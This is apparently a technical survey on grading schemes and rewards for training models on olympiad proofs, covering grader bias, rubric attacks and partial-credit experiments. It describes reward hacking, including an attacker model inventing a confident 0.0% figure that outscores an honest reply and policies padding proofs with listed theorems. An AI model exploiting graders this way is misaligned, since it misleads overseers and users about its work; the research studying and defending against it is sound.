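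The scheme and reference solution were also less useful than in the ProofBench study. They barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B worse. Ospanov and colleagues found that smaller models often could not follow the reference solution and made up parts of their assessment. How the proofs were made may also matter. Each is a correct solution with a few changes, so it closely resembles the reference, and a grader that matches the two step by step can easily miss the step that no longer works.

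Ospanov and colleagues reduced some of this generosity with a method called MABGrader. The model writes a defence of each score from 0 to 7 and then judges how fair these defences are. Over 16 rounds, it focuses on scores whose defences it has judged fair or that it has rarely examined. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's bias fell from +1.38 with a majority vote over 16 ordinary gradings to +0.34 with MABGrader, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hardly changed.

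### Why good average agreement is not enough for training

A grader can agree well with experts overall and still reward the wrong attempts when correct ones are rare. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of the two hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, all of which had critical errors. GPT-5 correctly rejected 41 of them (85%) but accepted the other seven. Giving it a correct solution or taking a majority vote over five judgements did not fix this.

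If one attempt in a hundred is correct, a grader that accepts it and 14.6% of the wrong ones accepts about fifteen attempts, fourteen of them wrong. Moshkov and colleagues' verifier had a similar weakness at the 2026 IMO, where its scores were too high only on the two problems the system had not solved.

Partial scores have the same problem. Suppose all sixteen attempts in a group deserve the same score, and the grader over-credits each with a probability of 10.8%, ProofGrader's overall rate. If the mistakes are independent, 84% of such groups contain at least one over-credited attempt, which training then reinforces.

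How much damage this does depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes tend to cancel over many groups, but consistently overrating proofs that look like the scheme does not. Mean absolute error does not distinguish the two. Taking the median of five runs improves ProofGrader only slightly, which suggests that most of its disagreement with the experts is not random variation between runs, though some of it may come from the experts' own inconsistency.

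Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues built a deliberately crude grader to show that agreement with human judges can come from features unrelated to mathematics. It marked a proof correct only if the proof contained three hyphens in a row and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". On the test set of the Open Proof Corpus, it agreed with the human judges 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used the hyphens to separate sections.

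Nobody would train a policy with this grader, but it makes the problem easy to see. Once a few attempts included the hyphens, training would make them more common until almost every proof without a triangle passed. The 65% agreement would disappear because it depended on proofs whose writers had no incentive to use the hyphens.

A real grader relies on better evidence, but may rely partly on style. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained a model to judge proofs. On a new set of contests, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On problems with numerical answers, where they had balanced correct and incorrect solutions, the share rose only from 60% to 63%. They suspect the model had mainly learned to notice missing justifications and be less lenient, rather than to follow the mathematics better. A policy could satisfy such a grader by adding justifications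 that look complete.

Choosing the best of sixteen proofs is a slightly harder test of a grader than average agreement with experts, because proofs that the grader overrates are more likely to be chosen. ProofGrader's choices kept improving as the number of proofs to choose from rose to sixteen, but o3 had written those proofs without feedback from ProofGrader. In training, the policy changes in response to each round of scores, so it can start writing kinds of proof that were rare or absent in the test.

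Feedback can lead to reward hacking even without training. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system that writes olympiad proofs using existing models. Most of the reported results come from an automated grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.93 with human scores, but experts also graded a full run with each of two models. The paper treats gaps between the automated and expert scores as possible signs of reward hacking while the system works on an answer. The same comparison is useful during training if experts grade new proofs from the current policy, not only the proofs used to approve the grader at the start.

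## How a grading scheme can be checked before it is used

ProofBench's experts and automated graders used the same grading schemes, so if a scheme gives points for the wrong thing, both can score an attempt wrongly and still agree. To find such a flaw, someone has to test the scheme itself, by reading it critically or by applying it to attempts whose proper score is already known.

### What experts found in generated schemes

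Before any grading began, Ma and colleagues had two experts read generated schemes in pairs and rate each one from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert grader's). A 2 meant the scheme was mostly correct but could be better in details such as special cases. In the second round, both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes a 2 or a 3. Ma and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the schemes in the final dataset were reasonable and high-quality. If that held for all 145 problems, about 22 would have a poor scheme, though the experts did not rate a scheme for every problem.

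The second round also tested whether the model writes better schemes after seeing human-written examples, and the examples did not help. Both experts more often preferred the scheme written without examples, one by 13 problems to 10 and the other by 17 to 8.

The experts' comments are more informative than their ratings. They thought the most serious fault was that many schemes gave points for stating a lemma, definition or formula without proving it or showing why it mattered. In training, a policy could collect these points by starting every attempt with a list of relevant theorems. Several schemes also deducted points for small calculation errors, although the instructions forbade this. Ma and colleagues revised the instructions after each round, so the final schemes may have fewer of these faults.

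A statement can deserve points even without a proof when finding it is the hard part. *The 6th US Ersatz Math Olympiad* (Chen, 2025), the report on the 2024 USEMO, includes a scheme that gives 2 points for writing down three equations about the corners of a rectangle. One of the three takes some work to find, and the more obvious equation, that the diagonals are equally long, doesn't count in its place. A model that writes schemes would also have to distinguish a useful discovery from an obvious remark.

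### Points for steps and points for results

The experts also noticed that generated schemes usually divide the points among the steps of the official solution. Their example was Problem 1 of the 2024 USEMO, which has a human-written scheme.

The problem has 1,001 stacks of coins, with one coin in the first, two in the second and so on. A move consists of picking two non-empty stacks and removing the greatest common divisor of their sizes from each. No pair may be picked twice. The contestant must find the largest possible number of moves, which is 250,500.

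A full solution must show how to make 250,500 moves and prove that no more are possible. To prove the limit, the official solution separates the 500 smallest stacks from the other 501. The small stacks contain 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 coins, and each move involving a small stack removes at least one of these coins, so there can be at most 125,250 such moves. The large stacks form 125,250 pairs, and each pair can be used only once. The total is therefore at most 250,500 moves.

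The human-written scheme gives points for how good a result the contestant proves:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| A method whose number of moves grows with the square of the number of stacks | 1 |
| A method that falls short of the maximum by at most a multiple of the number of stacks | 2 |
| A method that makes 250,500 moves | 4 |
| A proof that the maximum is below 250,750 | 1 |
| A proof that the maximum is at most 250,500 | 3 |

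The contestant gets the best score for a method plus the best score for an upper limit. The limit of 250,750 moves is easy to prove, because the stacks hold 501,501 coins and each move removes at least two. Proving it earns nothing, but any improvement on it earns a point, whatever argument the contestant uses.

A scheme based on the official steps might instead give a point for separating the small stacks from the large ones. A contestant who only made the separation would get the point, but one who proved a limit of 250,600 by a different argument would get nothing. Ma and colleagues' experts explain that a model cannot foresee other approaches without explicit examples. They suggest instructing the model to offer points for weaker versions of each result.

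This works best when progress has a natural measure, such as the strength of a bound. The polynomial problem has no obvious weaker version whose proof would deserve half credit, so a grading scheme for it has to rely more on credit for steps.

### How arbitrary the point values are

Ma and colleagues also measured how much scores depend on which scheme the grader receives. They kept o3 as the grader, gave it the reference solution each time, and replaced the original schemes with two new sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one set from the same instructions that had produced the originals, and o3 wrote the other.

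| Scheme given to the grader | Mean absolute error | Bias | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, also used by the experts | 0.964 | −0.01 | 0.502 |
| New scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.156 | +0.22 | 0.515 |
| New scheme by o3 | 1.196 | +0.02 | 0.460 |

Asking the same model for a second scheme increased the error by about 20%. The paper calls the original schemes "human" here, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those as well, so the result does not show that people write better schemes. It also does not show that the originals were better than the replacements, because the experts could see the originals when they graded, and their scores probably reflect some of the same choices about what each step is worth.

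Kendall's tau, which measures ranking agreement, did not fall with Gemini's new schemes. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how many points an attempt deserved rather than which attempt was better. This is encouraging for GRPO. But two schemes can agree equally well with the experts and still rank proofs differently from each other, and Ma and colleagues do not report how often the old and new schemes did so.

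A small change in points can reverse a ranking. The human scheme for the coin problem gives 4 points for the method and 3 for the upper limit, so a contestant who has only the method beats one who has only the limit. A scheme that gave 3 for the method and 4 for the limit would be just as easy to defend, and it would rank the second contestant higher.

Human schemes contain choices of this kind too. For Problem 3 of the same contest, a geometry problem, Chen lists separate points for two routes. A contestant who completes all but the final step of the first route gets 5 points, while one who proves either half of the second gets 2, although each has one piece left to prove. The difference may reflect how hard the missing pieces are, but training a policy on these scores would also push it toward the first route.

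### Attacking a scheme with a dishonest answer

An expert who reads a scheme may not foresee every way to earn its points. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, had a model look for them. They wrote 169 questions that pressed for a definite answer, each with a small set of documents that could not support one. An honest reply has to explain what is missing or contradictory. The test has four steps:

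1. A model writes a grading scheme from the question and the documents, without being told that the question has no answer.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the scheme and writes a reply designed to score as highly as possible.
3. A grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores this reply and a prepared honest one under the scheme.
4. A checking model compares the attacker's reply with a certificate, which lists what an honest reply must say and what it must not claim.

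The scheme fails if the attacker's reply breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question required a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents reported no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a scheme that gave 15 points for one exact percentage, 15 for using no cautious language and 20 for answering 0.0% on prevention, because there were no trials. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest reply, which explained that the documents did not support any figure, scored 36. The grader applied the scheme correctly, but the scheme treated a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect.

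Qin and colleagues tested grading schemes written by eleven models. On 150 of the questions, between 8% (Claude Opus 5) and 26% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the schemes failed. On 45 questions selected because earlier schemes had failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Schemes written directly from the certificates never failed on these 45, but the test's design partly guaranteed that result, because the checking model used the same certificates to decide what counted as dishonest.

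A deliberately bad scheme, which rewarded decisive answers and penalised hedging on every question, failed on 64% of the selected questions. Seven of the eleven models did at least as badly. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can help the attacker, because a scheme that gives points for a particular figure also reveals which figure to invent.

Rewriting a scheme often changed whether it failed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six schemes for each of the 45 questions, and for 27 of them, some schemes failed and others did not. A trainer therefore has to test the exact scheme that will be used, even if another scheme from the same model has passed. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5's schemes and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5's.

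The exact rates are uncertain because they depend heavily on the checking model. Qin and colleagues used the same set of 45 schemes, attacks and scores each time and changed only the model that checked for dishonesty. The failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6-sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These results also come from tests against a deliberate attacker. In a small trial without one, a model that had not seen the scheme wrote five replies to each of 18 questions. On the 13 questions with at least one honest reply, the reply that the scheme scored highest was always honest. The other five questions had no honest replies. So a scheme can choose well among ordinary answers and still fail against answers written to exploit it, and a policy may learn to write such answers.

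### Repairing schemes before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks of this kind to improve schemes. Its system, RubricArmor, starts with yes-or-no criteria that a model wrote from the question alone. An attacker then writes an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task in an important way, and names the fault. If the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault without seeing the criteria, another model revises the criteria.

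The system accepts a revision only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer agrees that the change is justified and doesn't exclude valid answers. It then looks for a bad answer that meets every criterion on the new list. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The original scheme checks only the capital's name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired scheme also checks which continent the city is in. In another example, a criterion requires a definition of convergence but doesn't state what a correct one contains, so a wrong definition passes. The repaired criterion states the correct meaning.

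Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the schemes on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, counting how often a scheme gave the better answer the higher score. Schemes written in one go were right 70.1% of the time, those from the best competing method 74.0% and the repaired ones 77.1%. On one of the two sets of mathematics questions, repair raised the figure from 70.6% to 83.3%. Repair hardly lengthened the schemes, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

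The method works well only when the attacker writes a deliberately bad answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the criteria but were not deliberately bad. Asking a model to criticise its own scheme therefore works less well than trying to exploit the scheme.

The repaired schemes also worked better as training rewards. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 questions from real chatbot conversations, and RubricArmor came first on 13 of 15 measures. The smallest model's win rate against a comparison model, adjusted for answer length, was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with unrepaired schemes and 24.3% after training with repaired ones.

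RubricArmor's attacker looks only for bad answers that get full marks, but on a very hard problem the damage comes from worthless attempts that earn 1 or 2 points out of 7. For proofs, the attacker would instead have to collect as many points as it could without proving anything useful. Every accepted repair also lowers the score of a bad answer. The reviewer considers whether the repair might hurt good answers too, but the system never grades a good answer to check.

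### Five tests on a small scheme

These studies suggest five tests that a trainer can run on a grading scheme for a proof. An invented example illustrates them with the problem of proving that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every positive whole number n. This problem is far too easy to need partial credit, but flaws in a scheme for it are easy to see.

The reference solution writes n³ − n as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is divisible by 6. Suppose a model writes this scheme:

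1. Factor the expression (2 points).
2. State that a product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 6 (2 points).
3. Show that one of the factors is even (1 point).
4. Show that one of the factors is a multiple of 3 (2 points).

The scheme also caps the score at 3 if the attempt does not discuss divisibility by 3.

**The reference solution should get 7.** It does.

**A restatement of the problem should get 0.** The test attempt repeats the problem and adds that products of three consecutive numbers are known to be divisible by 6. It gets 2 points for the second checkpoint even though it proves nothing.

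A correct proof by another route should get 7. The test attempt is a proof by induction. For n = 1, n³ − n is 0, which is divisible by 6. Going from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which is divisible by 6 because n(n + 1) is always even. This proof is complete, but it never uses the three factors, so a grader who applies the scheme literally gives it 0.

**A proof with a planted fatal error should stay under the cap.** The test attempt copies the reference solution but falsely claims that any odd factor must be a multiple of 3. In 4 × 5 × 6, the odd factor is 5. The attempt loses the last checkpoint and keeps the other 5 points. The cap does not apply, because the attempt discusses divisibility by 3.

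A repaired scheme gives 2 points for the factorisation, 2 for proving that the expression is even and 3 for proving that it is a multiple of 3, by any method. Unproved statements earn nothing, and any complete, correct proof earns 7. The cap of 3 now applies whenever the proof of divisibility by 3 is missing or wrong.

| Test attempt | Proper score | First scheme | Repaired scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
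| Reference solution | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Restatement | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Proof by induction | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Planted error | At most 3 | 5 | 3 |

**Two independently written schemes should rank attempts in the same order.** Suppose a second writer considers the factorisation the main idea and gives it 4 points, evenness 1 and divisibility by 3 the other 2. One attempt factors the expression and stops. Another never factors it, but proves divisibility by 3 by checking each possible remainder. The repaired scheme gives these attempts 2 and 3 points respectively, while the second writer's scheme gives them 4 and 2. The order is reversed, so the choice of scheme would change which attempt GRPO reinforces. Someone can then decide which attempt is the better start, or give both the same score.

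### What the tests can miss

Grading the reference solution with the scheme mainly catches mechanical mistakes, such as checkpoints that do not add up to 7 or a cap that applies to a correct proof. The reference solution will nearly always pass, because the scheme was written from it. This test cannot show that the scheme gives other attempts too many points.

The restatement test catches only the empty remarks that someone thought to try. It is stronger if an attacker that can see the scheme writes several of them. The test with another route needs a second proof, which may not exist for a research problem. It also doesn't check how the scheme grades unfinished work. For example, the repaired scheme gives the full induction proof 7 points, but an attempt that finds the term 3n(n + 1) without noticing that n(n + 1) is even gets nothing for evenness and, at most, the points for divisibility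 by 3.

Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues built TROJAN, a system that does it automatically. A model receives the reference solution, the scheme and a target score for each checkpoint, and damages the corresponding parts of the proof. It then checks and revises the result until the errors fit the targets. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, 83% of the target scores were within one point of the experts' scores.

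TROJAN assumes the scheme is correct and uses it to decide how many points each error loses, which suits a test of graders. To test the scheme itself, someone has to decide how serious an error is before looking at the scheme. Otherwise, they will never plant an error that no checkpoint covers. Planting an error in each important step in turn also helps, since a cap may limit the score when one step is wrong but not when another is.

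Two schemes can agree because they share a mistake, especially if one model wrote both from the same solution. They may also disagree on attempts that nobody has graded with both. The most useful attempts to compare them on are those by the current policy, because the scheme will have to rank similar attempts during training.

Every test also needs a grader, which can hide a flaw in the scheme or make a sound scheme look flawed. A strong grader with flexible instructions might give the induction proof 7 even under the first scheme, and the flaw would reappear when a cheaper grader took over. Strict instructions expose flaws in the scheme better. When a test fails, the score for each checkpoint shows whether the grader followed the scheme.

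The tests take little work compared with training. Grading four test attempts per problem is a quarter of the work of grading one group of sixteen, although writing good test attempts takes more effort.

### When the reference solution is wrong

All five tests can miss an error in the reference solution. Suppose the reference for the small problem had itself claimed that odd factors are multiples of 3, and the scheme gave 3 points for that claim. The reference would get 7, and a second scheme written from it would probably agree with the first. The induction proof would also get 7 and so wouldn't reveal the error, because the theorem is true and only the reference's argument is false. Attempts that repeated the false claim would get full marks, and an unfinished attempt with the correct reason could lose points for not matching the reference.

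A wrong final answer is easier to notice. If the reference for the coin problem gave 250,499 as the maximum, a correct proof by a different method would contradict it and fail the third test. Without that test, training would make the policy less likely to produce correct proofs.

Even careful people can miss errors in a problem statement. Chen reports that Problem 3 of the 2024 USEMO, as originally worded, was false for some triangles. He missed this while editing, and nobody noticed during the exam. As far as he could tell, the error did not affect any scores, and the published version requires the triangle to be acute. A policy that makes thousands of attempts is more likely to find such a case, and a scheme written from the official solution would have no points for pointing it out.

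Qin and colleagues found errors in their reference material when they changed the checking model. Of the 45 prepared honest replies, GPT-5.6-sol rejected three that the other two models had accepted. One left out cautions that its certificate required, one omitted a required figure, and one attributed a figure to the wrong organisation.

Ma and colleagues' scheme writer has to treat the official solution as correct, so a trainer could first have a different model grade that solution as an ordinary attempt, without revealing its source. Approval would be only weak evidence that the solution is correct, since graders often accept polished but false arguments, but a specific objection would give an expert something to check. People who grade attempts can also find problems in the reference solution. For the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues showed judges the reference solution beside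 each attempt and gave them a way to report such problems.

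## Training experiments that compare partial credit with all-or-nothing reward

A trainer who has checked the grading scheme and the grader may still not know whether partial credit will help the model solve more problems. The most direct test is to train two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with partial credit and one with all-or-nothing reward, and count the complete solutions each produces. The comparisons below use tasks where a program can check the final result, so a lenient grader cannot inflate the count. None of them uses proofs written in ordinary language.

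### Two instructions, one easier than the other

Shang and colleagues' theory predicts that a likely but mediocre answer can stall training, and they tested this prediction on a simple task. They took 4,000 prompts from a public dataset and added the same two instructions to each, such as that the response must start with a verb. A program checked whether an answer obeyed each instruction. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each instruction obeyed, while the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for obeying both and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct) with GRPO, sampling 32 to 96 answers per prompt.

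When a model obeyed both instructions about equally often at the start, it tended to learn both with either reward. When one instruction was much easier, the model might learn only that one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. This happened with all three models. But the researchers tried several pairs of instructions and reported those they considered representative, so the results show that partial credit can leave the harder instruction unlearned, but not how often.

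The all-or-nothing reward was also unreliable. In the main experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, the policy learned both instructions in only about half of the all-or-nothing runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on whether the policy produced enough fully correct answers during training. Results varied even between runs with the same random seed, because computations on graphics chips are not exactly repeatable.

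For some other pairs of instructions, the policy learned both quickly with partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. With the all-or-nothing reward, it sometimes did as well and sometimes learned neither, often because it almost never followed both at first. The starting success rates therefore aren't enough to predict which reward will work better.

Partial credit can let the easier instruction dominate in standard GRPO. Suppose that in a group of 96 answers, 47 obey neither instruction, 48 obey only the easy one and one obeys both. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the fully correct answer has an advantage of about 9.7 and every other answer about −0.1. Under partial credit, the fully correct answer's advantage falls to 2.8, and each of the 48 half-correct answers has an advantage of 0.9. Together, those 48 answers affect the policy update much more than the single correct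 one.

This handicap disappears once the policy always follows the easy instruction, because all scores are then 0.5 or 1, and standard GRPO gives these the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1. A lasting stall therefore suggests that the policy has by then almost stopped producing answers that follow the harder instruction.

### Tasks made of many steps

Fu and colleagues built tasks whose length they could vary. In Multi-Countdown, the model solves n separate puzzles, combining four numbers to reach a target in each. For example, it can make 82 from 20, 32, 59 and 75 as 59 − 20 − 32 + 75. In Matrix Manipulation, it applies n operations to a grid of numbers, such as rotating or reflecting it, and each operation starts from the result of the one before. The researchers compared an all-or-nothing reward, which requires every step to be right, with two kinds of partial credit: a single score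 for the share of steps completed, and a separate reward for each step.

The experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B on the puzzles and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the grids. Both models learned faster with a separate reward for each step than with the all-or-nothing reward, and the difference grew with the number of steps. It grew more slowly on the grids, where one mistake spoils every later step. These results agree with the signal-to-noise theory, but the tasks suit partial credit unusually well because every step is necessary, similar in difficulty to the others, and easy to check.

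GSM-Infinite is closer to ordinary reasoning. It generates word problems about quantities that depend on one another, and the researchers can choose how many operations a solution needs. Because the solutions have no natural turns, the researchers divided each attempt into up to four chunks and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite count the checkpoints reached by the end of each chunk. The table gives the share of problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved.

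| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| All-or-nothing | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each chunk | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Checkpoints, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Checkpoints, separate score per chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the all-or-nothing reward did about as well as the checkpoint rewards. On problems with 16 operations, the all-or-nothing reward barely improved the model, while both kinds of checkpoint reward raised its success rate several times over. On problems with 24 operations, only the reward that scored each chunk separately helped much.

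Rewarding logically correct text did worse than the all-or-nothing reward at every length. A policy can earn this reward by writing chunks that are free of mistakes but bring the solution no closer. A checkpoint reward avoids this problem because it depends on whether the attempt has reached something the solution needs.

Groups with no successful attempts do not fully explain why the all-or-nothing reward did so badly on longer problems. If each attempt had a 5.6% chance of success on every problem, about 60% of groups of sixteen attempts would contain at least one success. The successes may have been concentrated on a few problems, or some may have been lucky guesses that taught the policy nothing useful.

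### What else changed in the winning runs

Fu and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time on the problems with 24 operations.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without excluding attempts cut off by the length limit | 17.1% |
| With chunk length adjusted to each attempt | 14.8% |
| With division by the standard deviation | 7.1% |
| Without the added all-or-nothing reward | 6.3% |
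| All-or-nothing reward alone | 9.1% |
| Before training | 5.7% |

The full method adds an all-or-nothing reward to the partial credit. A policy trained on partial credit alone was hardly better than before training and worse than one trained on the all-or-nothing reward alone. The researchers found that the added reward helped the policy format its answers correctly and finish within the length limit. The policy seems to have learned different things from the two rewards, and it needed both on these problems.

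Dividing by the standard deviation, which can give one checkpoint as much weight as a complete solution, mattered almost as much. With this division, partial credit again did worse than the all-or-nothing reward.

The researchers' changes to standard GRPO include leaving out the division and excluding cut-off attempts, but the researchers do not report an all-or-nothing run with the same changes. Part of the difference between 19.1% and 9.1% could therefore come from the training method and not from partial credit.

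### Mathematics problems that the model almost never solves

The same researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 382 hard problems with numerical answers. The model had failed all sixteen attempts at each problem within a limit of about 8,000 tokens, but had solved each at least once after reading the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution.

The model solved none of the problems within the roughly 4,000 tokens allowed per attempt during training. The researchers used partial credit as the only reward for these problems, then gave the trained policies about 16,000 tokens.

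| Training reward | Success per attempt | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| All-or-nothing | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Logical correctness of each chunk | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| All-or-nothing, with the start of a solution shown for half the prompts | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Checkpoints, no credit for skipped prerequisites | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Checkpoints, with credit for skipped prerequisites | 3.5% | 14.8% |

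The all-or-nothing reward changed nothing because only about 0.2% of attempts produced anything to learn from, compared with about 95% with checkpoints. The increase in the last column corresponds to solving 57 of the original 382 problems in eight attempts, up from roughly nine. This is the clearest case in these experiments of partial credit leading to complete solutions that the all-or-nothing reward did not produce.

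The success rate per attempt was still only 3.5%. The final test reused the training problems with a longer limit, so it shows that the policy improved on these problems but not that it can solve similar new ones.

Doubling the length limit in training from 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens hardly helped. The resulting policy solved 3.9% of problems per attempt and 12.5% within eight attempts. At the longer limit, the policy could sometimes reach a final answer, and it learned to stop reasoning early and guess. At 4,000 tokens, all its reward came from intermediate checkpoints, so there was no incentive to rush to an answer. Credit for skipped prerequisites also made little difference at the longer limit.

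On easier problems, the choice of reward mattered less. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems from the Polaris dataset. The model solved 41.6% of held-out problems before training, 44.1% after training with the all-or-nothing reward and 45.9% after training with checkpoints. The all-or-nothing reward did better on the 2025 AIME, a US contest with numerical answers (56.0% compared with 53.5%), while checkpoints did better on another contest, HMMT (37.9% compared with 35.4%).

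### The share of tests a program passes

A program must pass every test to count as correct, but a trainer can give partial credit by rewarding the share of tests it passes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Beyond Binary*. Compared with the all-or-nothing reward, it left far fewer groups without a training signal, but the resulting policy solved fewer competitive programming problems from Codeforces on its first try.

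They traced the failure to the difficulty of the tests. In TACO, a large collection of programming problems, most tests were easy for the model before training. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the model's programs. Training made the imbalance worse because tests of medium difficulty gradually became easy too.

Suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. Program A passes all the easy tests but neither hard one, so it scores 0.90. Program B passes both hard tests but fails three easy ones because of a small mistake, so it scores 0.85. Training then favours program A, although program B may be one correction away from a full solution.

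Such a reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, where passing test j earns weight wⱼ. If a share ρⱼ of the attempts passes test j, the group's average reward is Σ wⱼ × ρⱼ. Wang and colleagues argue that the many easy tests raise this average, so a program can score above it mainly by passing more easy tests.

This explanation overstates the role of the average, which is the same for every attempt in the group and so cannot change their order. The bias is already present in the sum. A test that 95% of attempts pass separates successful attempts from failures as much as a test that 5% pass, since both have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05. If the suite has many more easy tests than hard ones, the easy tests account for most of the differences in score.

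Their remedy is to give each test the weight

wⱼ = e^(−αρⱼ) ÷ (Nⱼ + δ)

Here Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, α determines how strongly the reward favours hard tests, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. If α = 1, and 90% of attempts pass each easy test while 10% pass each hard one, the 18 easy tests are worth about 0.41 in total and the two hard ones about 0.90. Program A earns 0.41 and program B earns 1.24, so training now favours program B.

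The weights change with the policy, so passing a test earns less as more attempts pass it. Mahdavi and colleagues' approachability scores serve a similar purpose for proofs, but a model estimates each step's difficulty before training. Measured pass rates are more reliable than these estimates if the grader can identify each step correctly, which is much easier with a test suite than with a proof.

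The full method, VeRPO, also includes an all-or-nothing reward for passing the entire test suite. In the most favourable comparison, it raised the share of problems solved on the first try by 8.83 percentage points, and calculating the new weights added less than 0.02% to training time. Because this gain was measured with both rewards in use, the weighted partial credit may not account for all of it.

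### Why the comparisons disagree

The results vary partly because the policies started with very different chances of complete success. An all-or-nothing reward could not help on the 382 hard problems because the policy produced almost no complete solutions to reward. On the Polaris problems, the policy already succeeded often, so partial credit could add little. The results conflict most between these extremes, when full solutions are rare but the policy occasionally finds one during training.

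In that middle range, the relative difficulty of the parts matters a lot. In Multi-Countdown, the parts are equally hard and all count towards the result, so an attempt that earns more points is usually closer to success. When a task has one easy and one hard instruction, or a long list of easy tests, the policy can raise its score without improving on the part that prevents full success.

Proof grading schemes often combine the two difficulties, since full solutions are rare and a scheme may divide its points between routine steps and one hard idea. The experiments therefore support trying partial credit on proofs, but also reserving most of the points for the hard idea and adding a reward for complete solutions. Results on puzzles with equal steps are a poor guide to how well this will work.

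### Training a small model on proof schemes

Qu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, QED-Nano, on olympiad proofs. They collected about 5,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forum and from official competition solutions. They removed problems with images, very easy problems and anything from a 2025 competition. They also used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to check for doubtful problem statements, disagreements among posted solutions and large gaps in the reference proofs.

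Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point scheme for each remaining problem. The published examples contain faults like those experts found in earlier generated schemes. For a problem about a sequence built from the number of divisors of each term, the scheme gives a point for stating an upper bound on that number and explicitly does not require a proof. For a counting problem, the scheme gives a point for calculating the total number of pairs of paths, then lists the same calculation as earning no credit if the attempt gets no further. A grader has to work out that the point depends on later progress.

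The researchers chose a grader that balanced accuracy and speed. Before measuring each grader's error, they subtracted the average score for each problem, because raising the scores of all attempts at a problem equally doesn't affect GRPO training. On 438 solutions graded by people, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had an average error between 1.21 and 1.57 points, depending on its instructions. The best instructions were strict and told it to penalise an attempt for leaving out a step in the grading scheme.

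They also tested graders on attempts at 60 of the training problems, treating Gemini 3 Pro's scores as correct. GPT-OSS-20B had an error of 1.19 points, and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B had an error of 1.16. Adding a reference solution made both slightly worse. The team therefore used the smaller model with the scheme but no reference. This made training faster, but strict instructions may have led the grader to deduct points from valid proofs that took other approaches.

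The team first trained the policy to imitate proofs written by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model built for mathematics, and then applied reinforcement learning using GRPO with sixteen attempts per problem. Training also included rounds in which the policy continued from a summary of its earlier work. The team had removed problems on which the original model never succeeded, so only 2% to 3% of the remaining problems produced no success in sixteen attempts. The run therefore provides little evidence about problems that a policy almost never solves.

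The scores after each stage separate the effect of imitation from the effect of reinforcement learning. IMO-ProofBench and ProofBench contain proof problems, while IMO-AnswerBench contains problems whose final answers can be checked.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

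On IMO-ProofBench, imitation accounted for 19.1 points of the total gain and reinforcement learning for only 0.5. On ProofBench, imitation contributed 13.8 points and reinforcement learning 11.6. But on IMO-AnswerBench, reinforcement learning added 10 points and imitation less than 2.

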